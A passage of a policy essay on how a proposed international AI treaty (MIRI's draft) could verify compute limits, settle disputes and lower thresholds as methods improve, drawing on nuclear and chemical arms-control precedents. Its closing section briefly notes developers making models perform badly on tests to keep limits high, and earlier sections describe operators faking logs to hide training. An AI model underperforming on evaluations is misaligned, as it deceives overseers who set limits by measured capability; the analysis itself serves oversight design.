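The two explanations can also be true of the same government. Abecassis suggests that states may let private firms press ahead because they fear that intervening would spoil their chance of winning. Such a government has a motive not to ask what its companies are doing, so its ignorance is genuine but also serves its interests. A treaty should therefore make states responsible for finding out, whatever they knew at the time. A government's response to a complaint is better evidence of its intentions than the breach itself. If it discloses the facts and corrects the problem within, say, 30 days, the other parties can treat the breach as a mistake.

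### Remedies

A safety margin puts the legal limit below the level where danger begins, so that a few slices do little harm. The faster inspectors add up the slices, the smaller the margin can be. If the company in the example gains 39-fold at a steady rate over two years, it gains about 2.5-fold every six months. If inspectors review its whole record twice a year, the margin must be at least 2.5-fold, and larger if governments are slow to respond. If they notice only at the end, it must be 39-fold. American officials took a similar view of verification. Hafemeister quotes the negotiator Paul Nitze's standard of detecting any militarily significant breach in time to respond. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations.

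To see such a pattern, inspectors need running totals for each developer as well as for each model. They can't put everything into one total, because a better scaffold has no FLOP value. A workable record would have separate lines for post-training, model output bought for training, inference used for the developer's own projects, and large groups of agents working together. A big increase on any two lines within a year would trigger a review. The company would trigger one by month 12, before it enlarged its fleet. Governments need national totals too, or a state could avoid a review by giving each step to a different firm.

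A review of this kind can justify questions but seldom proves a violation. The 1985 White House directive considered five kinds of Soviet missile-defence activity together. It had found most of them ambiguous or poorly evidenced, so it could conclude only that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a national missile defence.

Small penalties, fixed in advance, would reduce the responder's losses from acting. In the model, the early steps go unpunished because the responder loses 20 points in a confrontation. If it lost only 2 by imposing a penalty, even the first step, with a suspected gain of 4.5, would be worth punishing. But the responder would be only 18% sure that it was punishing a cheat. Penalties should therefore apply to facts that inspectors can establish, such as a late declaration or an overrun, and not to suspected motives. A developer that exceeded its approved computation could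 lose five times the excess from its next allowance. If inspectors caught one overrun in five, the developer would lose as much computation as it gained, on average. Repeat offenders should also lose access to their chips for a time, because a rich company might otherwise accept the smaller allowance and keep exceeding it.

A duty to get approval before acting turns more of the ambiguous steps into clear breaches. SALT II required each side to announce the first launch of its one new type of missile, but not to get agreement beforehand that a modified missile still counted as old. If it had, the two sides would have argued about the SS-13's throw-weight before the SS-25 flew. Under an AI treaty, the company would need a ruling before it quadrupled its fleet or set hundreds of coordinated copies to work for weeks. It could still point to rising demand, but it would have to show the traffic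 figures first. If it went ahead without a ruling, it would be in breach whatever its reasons. This is probably the most useful of the four remedies, but also the easiest for a rival to abuse by refusing everything, so small requests should be approved automatically after 30 days unless inspectors give a technical reason to object.

Schelling suggests that a state that can't respond to every ambiguous provocation can also defend itself by getting a reputation for sometimes overreacting. Between nuclear powers that would be reckless, but random audits create some of the same uncertainty safely. If every declared step has a 20% chance of a full audit, a developer that takes four steps has a 59% chance of at least one. Dividing the same work into ten steps raises the chance to 89%. Audits would not reach developers who declare nothing, such as the five programmers with 16 chips of their own.

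## Settling disputes over alleged violations

When inspectors report that a data centre broke a limit, the accused government may dispute what happened, how much computation was used, or what the treaty's words mean. A site visit may settle whether chips were training a model, and a better formula may settle how much computation they used, but neither helps if two governments read the same clause differently. Nuclear arms control has a well-documented case of each kind of disagreement.

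### What happened: Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also created a Special Verification Commission, where the parties could discuss complaints.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of how Russia hid a banned missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed long test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each flight looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

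American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). They raised it with Russia in 2013 and made the allegation public in 2014, but did not call a meeting of the treaty's commission until October 2016. The commission had not met for at least 13 years, according to *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016). Either side could call a meeting, but the commission could adopt measures only if both agreed. Meetings in November 2016 and December 2017 made no progress.

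The dispute was hard to settle partly because each side wanted the other to reveal something first. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the missile. Russia did not acknowledge the 9M729's existence until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said the missile flew less than 480 kilometres.

Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty* suggested using the commission to arrange an exhibition of the 9M729 missile for American technical experts. In January 2019 Russia offered something similar, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American and NATO officials stayed away, and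 the Americans argued that displaying a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Public evidence of the missile's range came six years later from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes fragments marked 9M729 from an attack on a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. A military source said the missile had flown over 1,200 kilometres. This strongly supports the American charge, although Russia could have changed the design after the treaty ended.

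An AI treaty can avoid some of this by relying on sensors that both governments have installed and tested, because the accuser then has no secret source to protect. If the accusation rests on a spy's report or an intercepted message, the accuser will have to choose, as Washington did, between proving its case and protecting its source.

### How large it was: the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. American scientists had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated the yield of each explosion from distant earthquake instruments. The formula has roughly this form:

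magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers as stronger in Kazakhstan. If scientists apply Nevada's value of *a* to a Soviet test when the true value is 0.3 higher, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be 377 kilotons.

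Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this kind of error for false charges of Soviet cheating, which the US government eventually withdrew. The correction was itself disputed. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation complained that the Carter administration introduced a correction in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that tests of about 300 kilotons became legal on paper. The correction was justified, though critics had reason to be suspicious of a government that changed its formula after seeing the results. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

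Random error remains even when *a* is right. Suppose scientists can estimate a yield to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. A country that always tested at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would appear to break it half the time, and about one test in 40 would measure above 300 kilotons.

The Reagan administration didn't think distant instruments were accurate enough. *Test ban compliance* reports that it turned to CORRTEX, which measures an explosion on site. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield, to within about 30% by American estimates. In August and September 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own site, and scientists from both countries measured it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these Joint Verification Experiments with leading to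 ratification in December 1990, sixteen years after the treaty was signed. New rules provided for on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

Negotiators had also allowed for honest mistakes. Van der Vink and Paine describe a "whoops" clause that excused one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers couldn't predict a bomb's exact yield. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for industrial work such as excavation, so neither country could avoid the limit by calling a weapon test a construction project.

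Utilisation complicates hardware-based estimates of computation, as geology complicated seismologists' estimates. The parties to an AI treaty should hold their own joint experiments before either accuses the other of a violation. Inspectors from both countries could run training jobs with a known number of operations on each common type of chip, using both sides' instruments. The results would let them agree on factors, with error ranges, for converting power readings and chip-hours into estimates of computation. An estimate whose range included the limit would justify an examination of the training code, but not a finding of violation.

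### What the words mean: "nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any "nuclear explosion" without defining one. Weapons scientists can compress plutonium with ordinary explosives so gently that no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. More compression does start one, which may release less energy than a kilogram of TNT. The United States considers the first experiment legal and the second illegal, a reading known as the zero-yield standard. Russia has publicly accepted the same standard, but the treaty contains no wording that an accuser could cite.

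In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* notes that an American compliance report raised alleged Russian testing along with the 9M729 missile. American officials also voiced concern about activity at China's Lop Nur test site. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the military to resume testing nuclear weapons, citing other countries' programmes, Reuters reported. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions, so "test" could refer to work with or without a nuclear explosion.

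The charge against China became specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the shock to hide it. China denied this. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. The network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

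The two governments also disagree about what happened in the Chinese case, so a definition would not have settled it. Inspectors can't visit the site because the treaty has never come into force. The United States and China haven't ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. If it were in force, 30 of the 51 members of its council could order an inspection.

MIRI's phrase "materially advance toward" superintelligence would be harder to apply than "nuclear explosion", because no instrument can measure such an advance, however large. Negotiators could agree on several dozen worked cases and record whether each is legal, instead of trying to perfect the phrase. They could begin with the start-up, the university group, the cloud company and the five programmers. Governments would then have fewer cases to argue about, though they would still disagree about those that fell between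 the examples.

### What treaty bodies have managed to settle

The bodies that handle such disputes range from two governments talking in private to large councils with their own inspectors.

| Body | Members | Secrecy | Evidence | Deadlines | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (1972) | US and Soviet Union | Private unless both agreed to publish | National intelligence and whatever each side volunteered | None | Both had to agree |
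| Special Verification Commission (1987) | US and Soviet successor states | Mostly private | The same | None, but any party could call a meeting | By agreement |
| Joint Commission of the Iran deal (2015) | Iran, six powers and the EU | Confidential by default | Reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 24 days to settle access to a site | Usually consensus, but five of eight votes for access |
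| Executive Council of the chemical weapons organisation (1997) | 41 states | Closed meetings, some published findings | Its own inspectors and designated laboratories | 10 days to answer a question, 12 hours to block a challenge inspection | Two-thirds, or three-quarters to block a challenge inspection |
| IAEA Board of Governors (1957) | 35 states | Closed meetings, though reports often become public | Its own inspectors and members' intelligence | None fixed | Usually a simple majority |

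The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled complaints under the missile treaties of the 1970s, was good at resolving practical problems. In 1976, for example, the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers and finished the job within months. The commission's privacy helped because neither government had to back down in public.

The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. In 1983 the United States detected one under construction in the Soviet interior, facing northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it looked exactly like other Soviet early-warning radars. The Soviet Union stopped construction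 in 1987, admitted a technical violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. The physical facts had been visible from satellites throughout, but the Soviet government had changed, and its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations with the United States.

The Iran deal's Joint Commission dealt with a smaller problem in 2016. Iran's stock of heavy water, which certain reactors need, twice exceeded 130 tonnes, reaching 130.9 in February and 130.1 in November. The deal described 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, so Iran argued that the figure wasn't a strict limit. Iran exported some of the surplus, which ended the immediate problem but left the disagreement over the wording unresolved. The commission could not resolve the crisis when the United States left the deal in 2018, or when Iran later far exceeded its limits on enriched uranium. Britain, France and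 Germany restored United Nations sanctions in September 2025 through a procedure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

The chemical weapons organisation has gone furthest in establishing facts that a government denies. In 2018 its members voted, over the objections of Russia and others, to let it name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, but the organisation couldn't punish anyone or force President Assad's government to disclose everything it had.

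The IAEA Board can also reach a finding that the accused rejects. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. It had planned the campaign long before, so the vote didn't cause the attack, but the sequence shows how little time a legal finding may leave for diplomacy.

Majority voting and independent inspectors have produced clearer findings than private talks between rivals. But no body has settled a serious dispute with a great power against that power's will. MIRI's draft would have to do this, because its first two parties would be great powers.

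### MIRI's dispute procedure

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, any party may complain about another by notifying the accused, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. Scher and colleagues halved the 10 days allowed by the chemical weapons treaty because software moves quickly, and say that 5 days may still be too long.

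An accuser that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the Council for help. The Council can collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks and military strikes.

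Scher and colleagues hope this timetable is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. But Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling and no consequence for a late or empty reply. It also doesn't require the accused to preserve its records. In five days an operator could delete logs and carry the trained model out of the building. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

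Voting is a bigger problem. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but its first members would be the United States and China, and both must agree to every inspection or finding. The procedure could work well against a third country, which would have no vote. But if China accused the United States, the United States could block the inspection, the finding and the penalty. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including orders to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify.

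The accuser would still be informed after a veto, because both powers receive all the technical body's data and run their own intelligence efforts. But its only lawful step beyond a letter would be a Protective Action, which Article XII lets a state take on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the attacker could block a ruling that its strike was disproportionate.

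*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different Council. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and no member has a veto. The 36-hour and 5-day deadlines are the same.

If eight members voted to inspect an American site, the United States could still refuse entry, but its refusal would be an open breach of the treaty and easier for other governments to act on. However, the same rule would let eight states, perhaps none with much of an AI industry, send inspectors into the most sensitive facilities of either great power, so neither is likely to sign a treaty on those terms.

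MIRI says it modelled its inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but it reversed that treaty's voting rule. Under the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No government requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century, partly because a request is a public accusation.

The INF Treaty offers a better model for two rivals. Each side had the right to a fixed number of short-notice inspections, starting at 20 a year, without a vote or an accusation. MIRI's draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Negotiators could give the United States and China the right to ten each in the other's territory and still require a Council vote for the rest. They should also change the rule that the accused country must approve the inspection team. Both sides could approve a list of inspectors once a year,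 so that neither could delay a visit by objecting to individual inspectors.

### Who has to prove what

Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser has to prove only that the run took place, exceeded a limit and had no approval.

This is partly reasonable, because the developer knows its own plans better than a rival can. But the presumption also covers a company that exceeds 10^23 FLOP by a tenth while improving a translation model, and the text gives the company no way to rebut it. The presumption could therefore expose the company to Protective Actions, which are lawful only against activities aimed at superintelligence. The company's main protection would be the requirement that such actions be necessary and proportionate.

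A fairer rule would let the developer overturn the presumption by handing over the model, code and data for inspection within a short time. More severe responses should also require stronger proof. Reasonable suspicion is enough to freeze records and pause a job. Taking away chips should require that a violation be much more likely than not. A military strike should require near certainty about both the facts and the danger, and a presumption can't provide that certainty.

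### A disputed fine-tuning run

Suppose sensors at a declared American data centre indicate that 1,024 H100s spent eight and a half days training a model. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times MIRI's limit on post-training. Nobody had approved a training run, but the operator says the chips were running inference on a large batch of customers' prompts, which is not subject to a limit.

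The alarm alone proves little. If inspectors expected one in 100 jobs like this to be secret training, an alarm with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured would raise the chance that this job is secret training to about one in four. That is enough to justify demanding records.

| Record | What it would show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of the model before and after | Whether the model in service changed | Almost nothing |
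| Log of jobs on each chip | Which program ran, when and where | The size and timing of the company's projects |
| Prompts and answers | Whether the declared inference took place | Customers' medical, legal or military information |
| Readings of network traffic | Whether the chips exchanged parameter changes | The pace of work and the sensors' weaknesses |
| Training code and saved copies of the model, if they exist | The exact number of operations | The company's methods and parameters |

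A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints would show that the model in service was unchanged, but the operator could still have trained a copy. The prompts and answers are better evidence. For a model the size of R1, 3 × 10^23 FLOP of inference means reading or writing about 4 trillion tokens, or some 16 terabytes of text. Inference often runs less efficiently, so the true figure might be a quarter of that. An operator who could produce only a few gigabytes would have to explain the shortfall.

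Inspectors wouldn't need to read the whole inference log. If the estimate of 3 × 10^23 is right, the job could have broken the limit only if at least a third of the work was training. In that case, at least a third of the log would be false. If inspectors chose 12 segments at random, reran the prompts and compared the answers, they would have a 99% chance of including at least one false segment.

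This works only if the operator couldn't write the log afterwards. Otherwise, it could generate genuine answers on other chips during the five days it has to reply. Operators should give inspectors a fingerprint of their logs every hour, before any dispute arises. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but it prevents anyone from replacing them later. An operator could still prepare false records in advance, but faking a third of this job would take roughly 70,000 chip-hours elsewhere.

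The same readings can lead to all three disputes, because an operator whose log proves false may change its story. It could admit to training but say that utilisation was only 13%, which would put the run just under 10^23 FLOP. The dispute would then be about the run's size, and a count of operations from the training code would settle it. Or the operator could say that it had used the chips to generate examples for a later, much smaller fine-tuning run. MIRI's definition of a training run doesn't clearly include that work, so the two sides would have to settle whether it counts.

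MIRI's draft is unclear about who would see the evidence. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If that body collected the customers' prompts, the Chinese government would get them. The book's version keeps data about declared runs confidential unless the agency finds a violation, in which case every party gets enough evidence to judge for itself. This protects companies better, but a government that distrusted the agency couldn't check a decision to clear the accused.

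The best compromise is to keep the evidence on site. Inspectors from both countries would rerun the 12 segments on a small cluster they had both checked, with customers' names removed, and only the result of each comparison would leave the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and report that three, including MIRI's, provide for rerunning declared work. Four, not including MIRI's, provide for proof of training, which lets a developer show what a run did while keeping its data private. Proof of training wouldn't help an operator who says there was no run, so that operator has to account for how its chips were used during that time.

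The operator should carry that burden because it alone holds the records. If the records are missing, inspectors should count the whole job as training and keep the 1,024 chips switched off until the dispute ends. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $49,000 a day, which the accuser could refund if the charge proved false. But this rule must not combine with Article II's presumption. Otherwise, if a hard drive failed and the logs were lost, the job would count as training, unauthorised training would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and China could claim a legal right to bomb the data centre.

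## Revising the line as methods improve

A limit of 10^24 FLOP will weaken even if the parties never argue about whether a run crossed it, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same computation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the design formula, nearly eight times MIRI's Strict Threshold. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. MIRI's draft would have prohibited the first model, but the second would have been below the limit. Some of the improvement came from inference, since the newer model writes much longer answers.

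### How fast methods improve

MIRI's figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year.

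Later estimates are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of a dozen scores on a general index of tests. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but the results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One reader called the method unreliable, but still forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one high score.

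Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, also now gives a higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining, whereas the later figures include gains from post-training. Early reasoning models alone improved results on some science and maths tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Scher also measured the rate of catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can train on the leader's output. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 3% of the training compute. The rate of catching up is more relevant to MIRI's draft, because the draft's limit is below today's frontier. However, Scher's figures may be too high, because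 developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests that make up such indexes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that falling prices overstate progress, and that after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of running models has fallen at close to the old pretraining rate.

A cap on compute might by itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Developers would have gained much less from the switch if they had not kept increasing their compute. But the experiments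 stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this conclusion depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

For planning, threefold is a reasonable low figure and tenfold a reasonable middle one.

### What three years would do to the limit

If methods improve threefold a year, each operation becomes 27 times as effective after three years, and if they improve tenfold a year, 1,000 times. To hold capability where it was when the treaty took effect, negotiators would have to divide every compute threshold in MIRI's draft by the same factor.

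| | At the start | After three years at 3× | After three years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth in the original methods | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Strict Threshold needed to stand still | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 |
| Post-training Threshold needed | 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^21 | 10^20 |
| Monitored Threshold needed | 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 10^19 |
| Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.6 | 0.016 |

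In the last column, a developer who obeyed MIRI's limit could match a 10^27 FLOP run that used the original methods. Aguirre and Miotti's group would set their much looser bans at that level.

The cluster limit is the bigger problem. It would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years at threefold a year, or 14 months at tenfold. After three years at tenfold, it would be 0.016 of an H100, which is slower than an ordinary gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar buys 49% more AI chip performance each year, or 3.3 times as much after three years. If rental prices fell in step with this, a run that cost $560,000 at the start would cost about $6,300 after three years at threefold, and $170 at tenfold.

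### Could the limit fall to ordinary computers?

If the treaty has to lower its limits to match these numbers, it will end up regulating people's laptops. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that this would happen if progress continued. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, says that governing compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

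MIRI replies that the research restrictions are meant to prevent this. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. They don't have to stop progress completely. If progress, measured in orders of magnitude, were ten times slower, a tenfold yearly gain would become 1.26-fold, and the cluster limit would take 12 years to reach one H100 instead of 14 months. That slowdown is in line with the high end of Scher's guess about research effort under a ban.

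That is a useful amount of time, but the calculation is optimistic. Permitted models could do some of the missing research. Developers could also improve by copying one another. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A company far behind could gain a great deal from methods its rivals already used before the treaty, and a ban on new research would not prevent that. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone gave a 7.2-fold gain, about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

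The research limits answer the objection only if they work, and the treaty still needs a way to check whether they do.

### Testing the list of approved techniques

The draft's AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved techniques for monitored runs, is one such check. An unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Suppose the list includes the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the program reinforces those that score above the average for that question. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A company proposes a small variation, with only four attempts at each question the model always gets right and 256 at each question it hardly ever solves. If there are twenty easy questions for every hard one, the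 total number of attempts stays the same.

The change might take twenty lines of code, but it could matter a lot. Suppose a model solves a hard question once in 200 attempts on average. With about 16 attempts, it has an 8% chance of at least one success to learn from. With about 256, the chance is 72%.

The variation is legal if the list describes techniques in general terms, such as "reinforcement learning with grouped attempts". If the list specifies exact code, both the variation and bug fixes are illegal. The draft lets the technical body approve "small modifications" to a run in advance, but it has no test for what counts as small, and the number of changed lines would be a bad one.

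Inspectors should measure a new method's effect by training the same model with the old method and the new one, then comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same score. They would need to do this at several sizes, because a method that looks harmless in a small test can be very powerful near the limit. The transformer's advantage, for example, grew fourfold when the compute grew thirtyfold. Inspectors would need to refuse any change whose advantage kept growing.

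The rules would need a fixed baseline for measuring changes, as SALT II had for missiles, because ten changes that each cut the required compute by 10% would together cut it by about 65%.

The list has two gaps that better definitions won't close. It doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, where most experiments with new methods would take place. It also does little to limit gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of recent progress. A company can use much better training problems with a method that has been on the list for years. Inspectors can see the training data for monitored runs, so they could repeat part of the training on an older dataset to see how much of the improvement came from the new one.

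### Emergency changes that lapse

The draft would also let the technical body's Director-General immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

A thirty-day order is long enough to stop a dangerous run but too short for a change to the cluster limit. The draft gives states 120 days to find and move clusters when the treaty begins, so if the Director-General lowered the limit from 16 H100s to 8, the change could lapse before most owners had complied. The draft also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same order when it expires, which would make a temporary power permanent. It should forbid the Director-General from reissuing an order without new evidence.

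The version of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let a majority of the 15-member council keep the change in force. That removes the veto, but a great power might then have to accept a limit it had voted against.

### How two treaties update their technical terms

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers without a new ratification. In June 1990 they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 in developed countries. This adjustment took effect in March 1991, about eight months later. Proposals must circulate for six months before the parties decide on them, so the whole process took at least 14 months.

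The parties to the Montreal Protocol try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they can't, under the current rules they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. A state that loses the vote can't opt out without leaving the protocol. Adding a new chemical, however, takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, a group of refrigerants. That amendment took effect in January 2019, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

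The chemical weapons treaty has a separate procedure for changing its lists of declared chemicals. After the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed that October to add two families of Novichok chemicals. The treaty's council recommended the change in January 2019. The change would have passed if no party had objected within 90 days, but Russia, which had proposed its own list, objected. The full conference adopted versions of both lists by consensus that November, and they took effect in June 2020.

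| | Montreal adjustment, 1990 | Chemical schedules, 2019 | MIRI's emergency change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal to effect | At least 14 months | Just under 20 months | Immediate, for 30 days |
| Who could refuse | No single state | One state could force a conference vote, which needed two-thirds | The US or China, after 30 days |
| Growth in what a fixed FLOP limit is worth over that time, at 3× to 10× a year | 3.6-fold to 15-fold | 6-fold to 44-fold | 1.1-fold to 1.2-fold |

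The delay in adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did limited harm because the convention already banned chemical weapons that weren't listed. MIRI's threshold defines what is banned, so a 20-month delay in revising it would let developers legally train much more capable models.

The Montreal rule is the better model for lowering a numerical limit, and it also suggests which changes adjustments should not cover. Lowering the limit on training tightens a duty that states have already accepted, so it could work like an adjustment. A first limit on inference would be a new duty, so it should require ratification.

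### Who agrees to a lower limit

A state that ratifies a limit of 10^24 FLOP has not clearly agreed to a limit of 3.7 × 10^22. Under MIRI's draft, it might have to accept the lower limit anyway, since even amendments to the main text take effect once the United States and China agree. Other parties can only make recommendations. In the book's version, by contrast, any one state can block an amendment. If the council has recommended the amendment, the state must reject it within 90 days to block it.

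The great powers could also dispute each revision. If the United States said that methods were improving threefold a year and China said twentyfold, both could cite published research, and after three years their proposed limits would differ by a factor of about 300. The companies that knew most about recent progress would also have the strongest reasons to understate it. Developers with a run under way when the limit fell would want to finish it. The fairest rule would let them finish runs that inspectors had approved before the proposal became public, but not runs they rushed to start afterwards.

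An automatic schedule avoids a yearly negotiation. For example, the limit could fall threefold every year unless the United States and China both agreed to cancel the cut. Neither country could then keep a weakening limit in place by vetoing a change. But the schedule would be either too strict or too loose. If research restrictions worked well, it would ban harmless models. If methods still improved tenfold a year, a run at the limit would have 37 times as much effective compute after three years, despite the cuts.

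Expiry dates force governments to look at the evidence again. MIRI's draft has no end date and calls for a review conference every three years, although Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. It should be, given how much can change in three years. The most important choice is which rule applies if the parties fail to renew a limit. A state that wants to race can refuse to renew if training would then become unrestricted, whereas a stricter default limit gives both sides a reason to negotiate.

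The parties could use measured capability to decide how far to lower the limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and tracks how those scores change. It uses evaluations of about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, and presents a way to get nearly the same result with about a fifth of the testing. A treaty body could use a similar method on declared models. If the best models trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP matched the best models trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect, the limit would fall to 3 × 10^23.

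This approach responds to actual progress, but only after someone declares a model that shows it. It would miss secret methods, and developers who wanted to keep the limit high would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. It therefore works better for correcting an automatic schedule than for replacing one.

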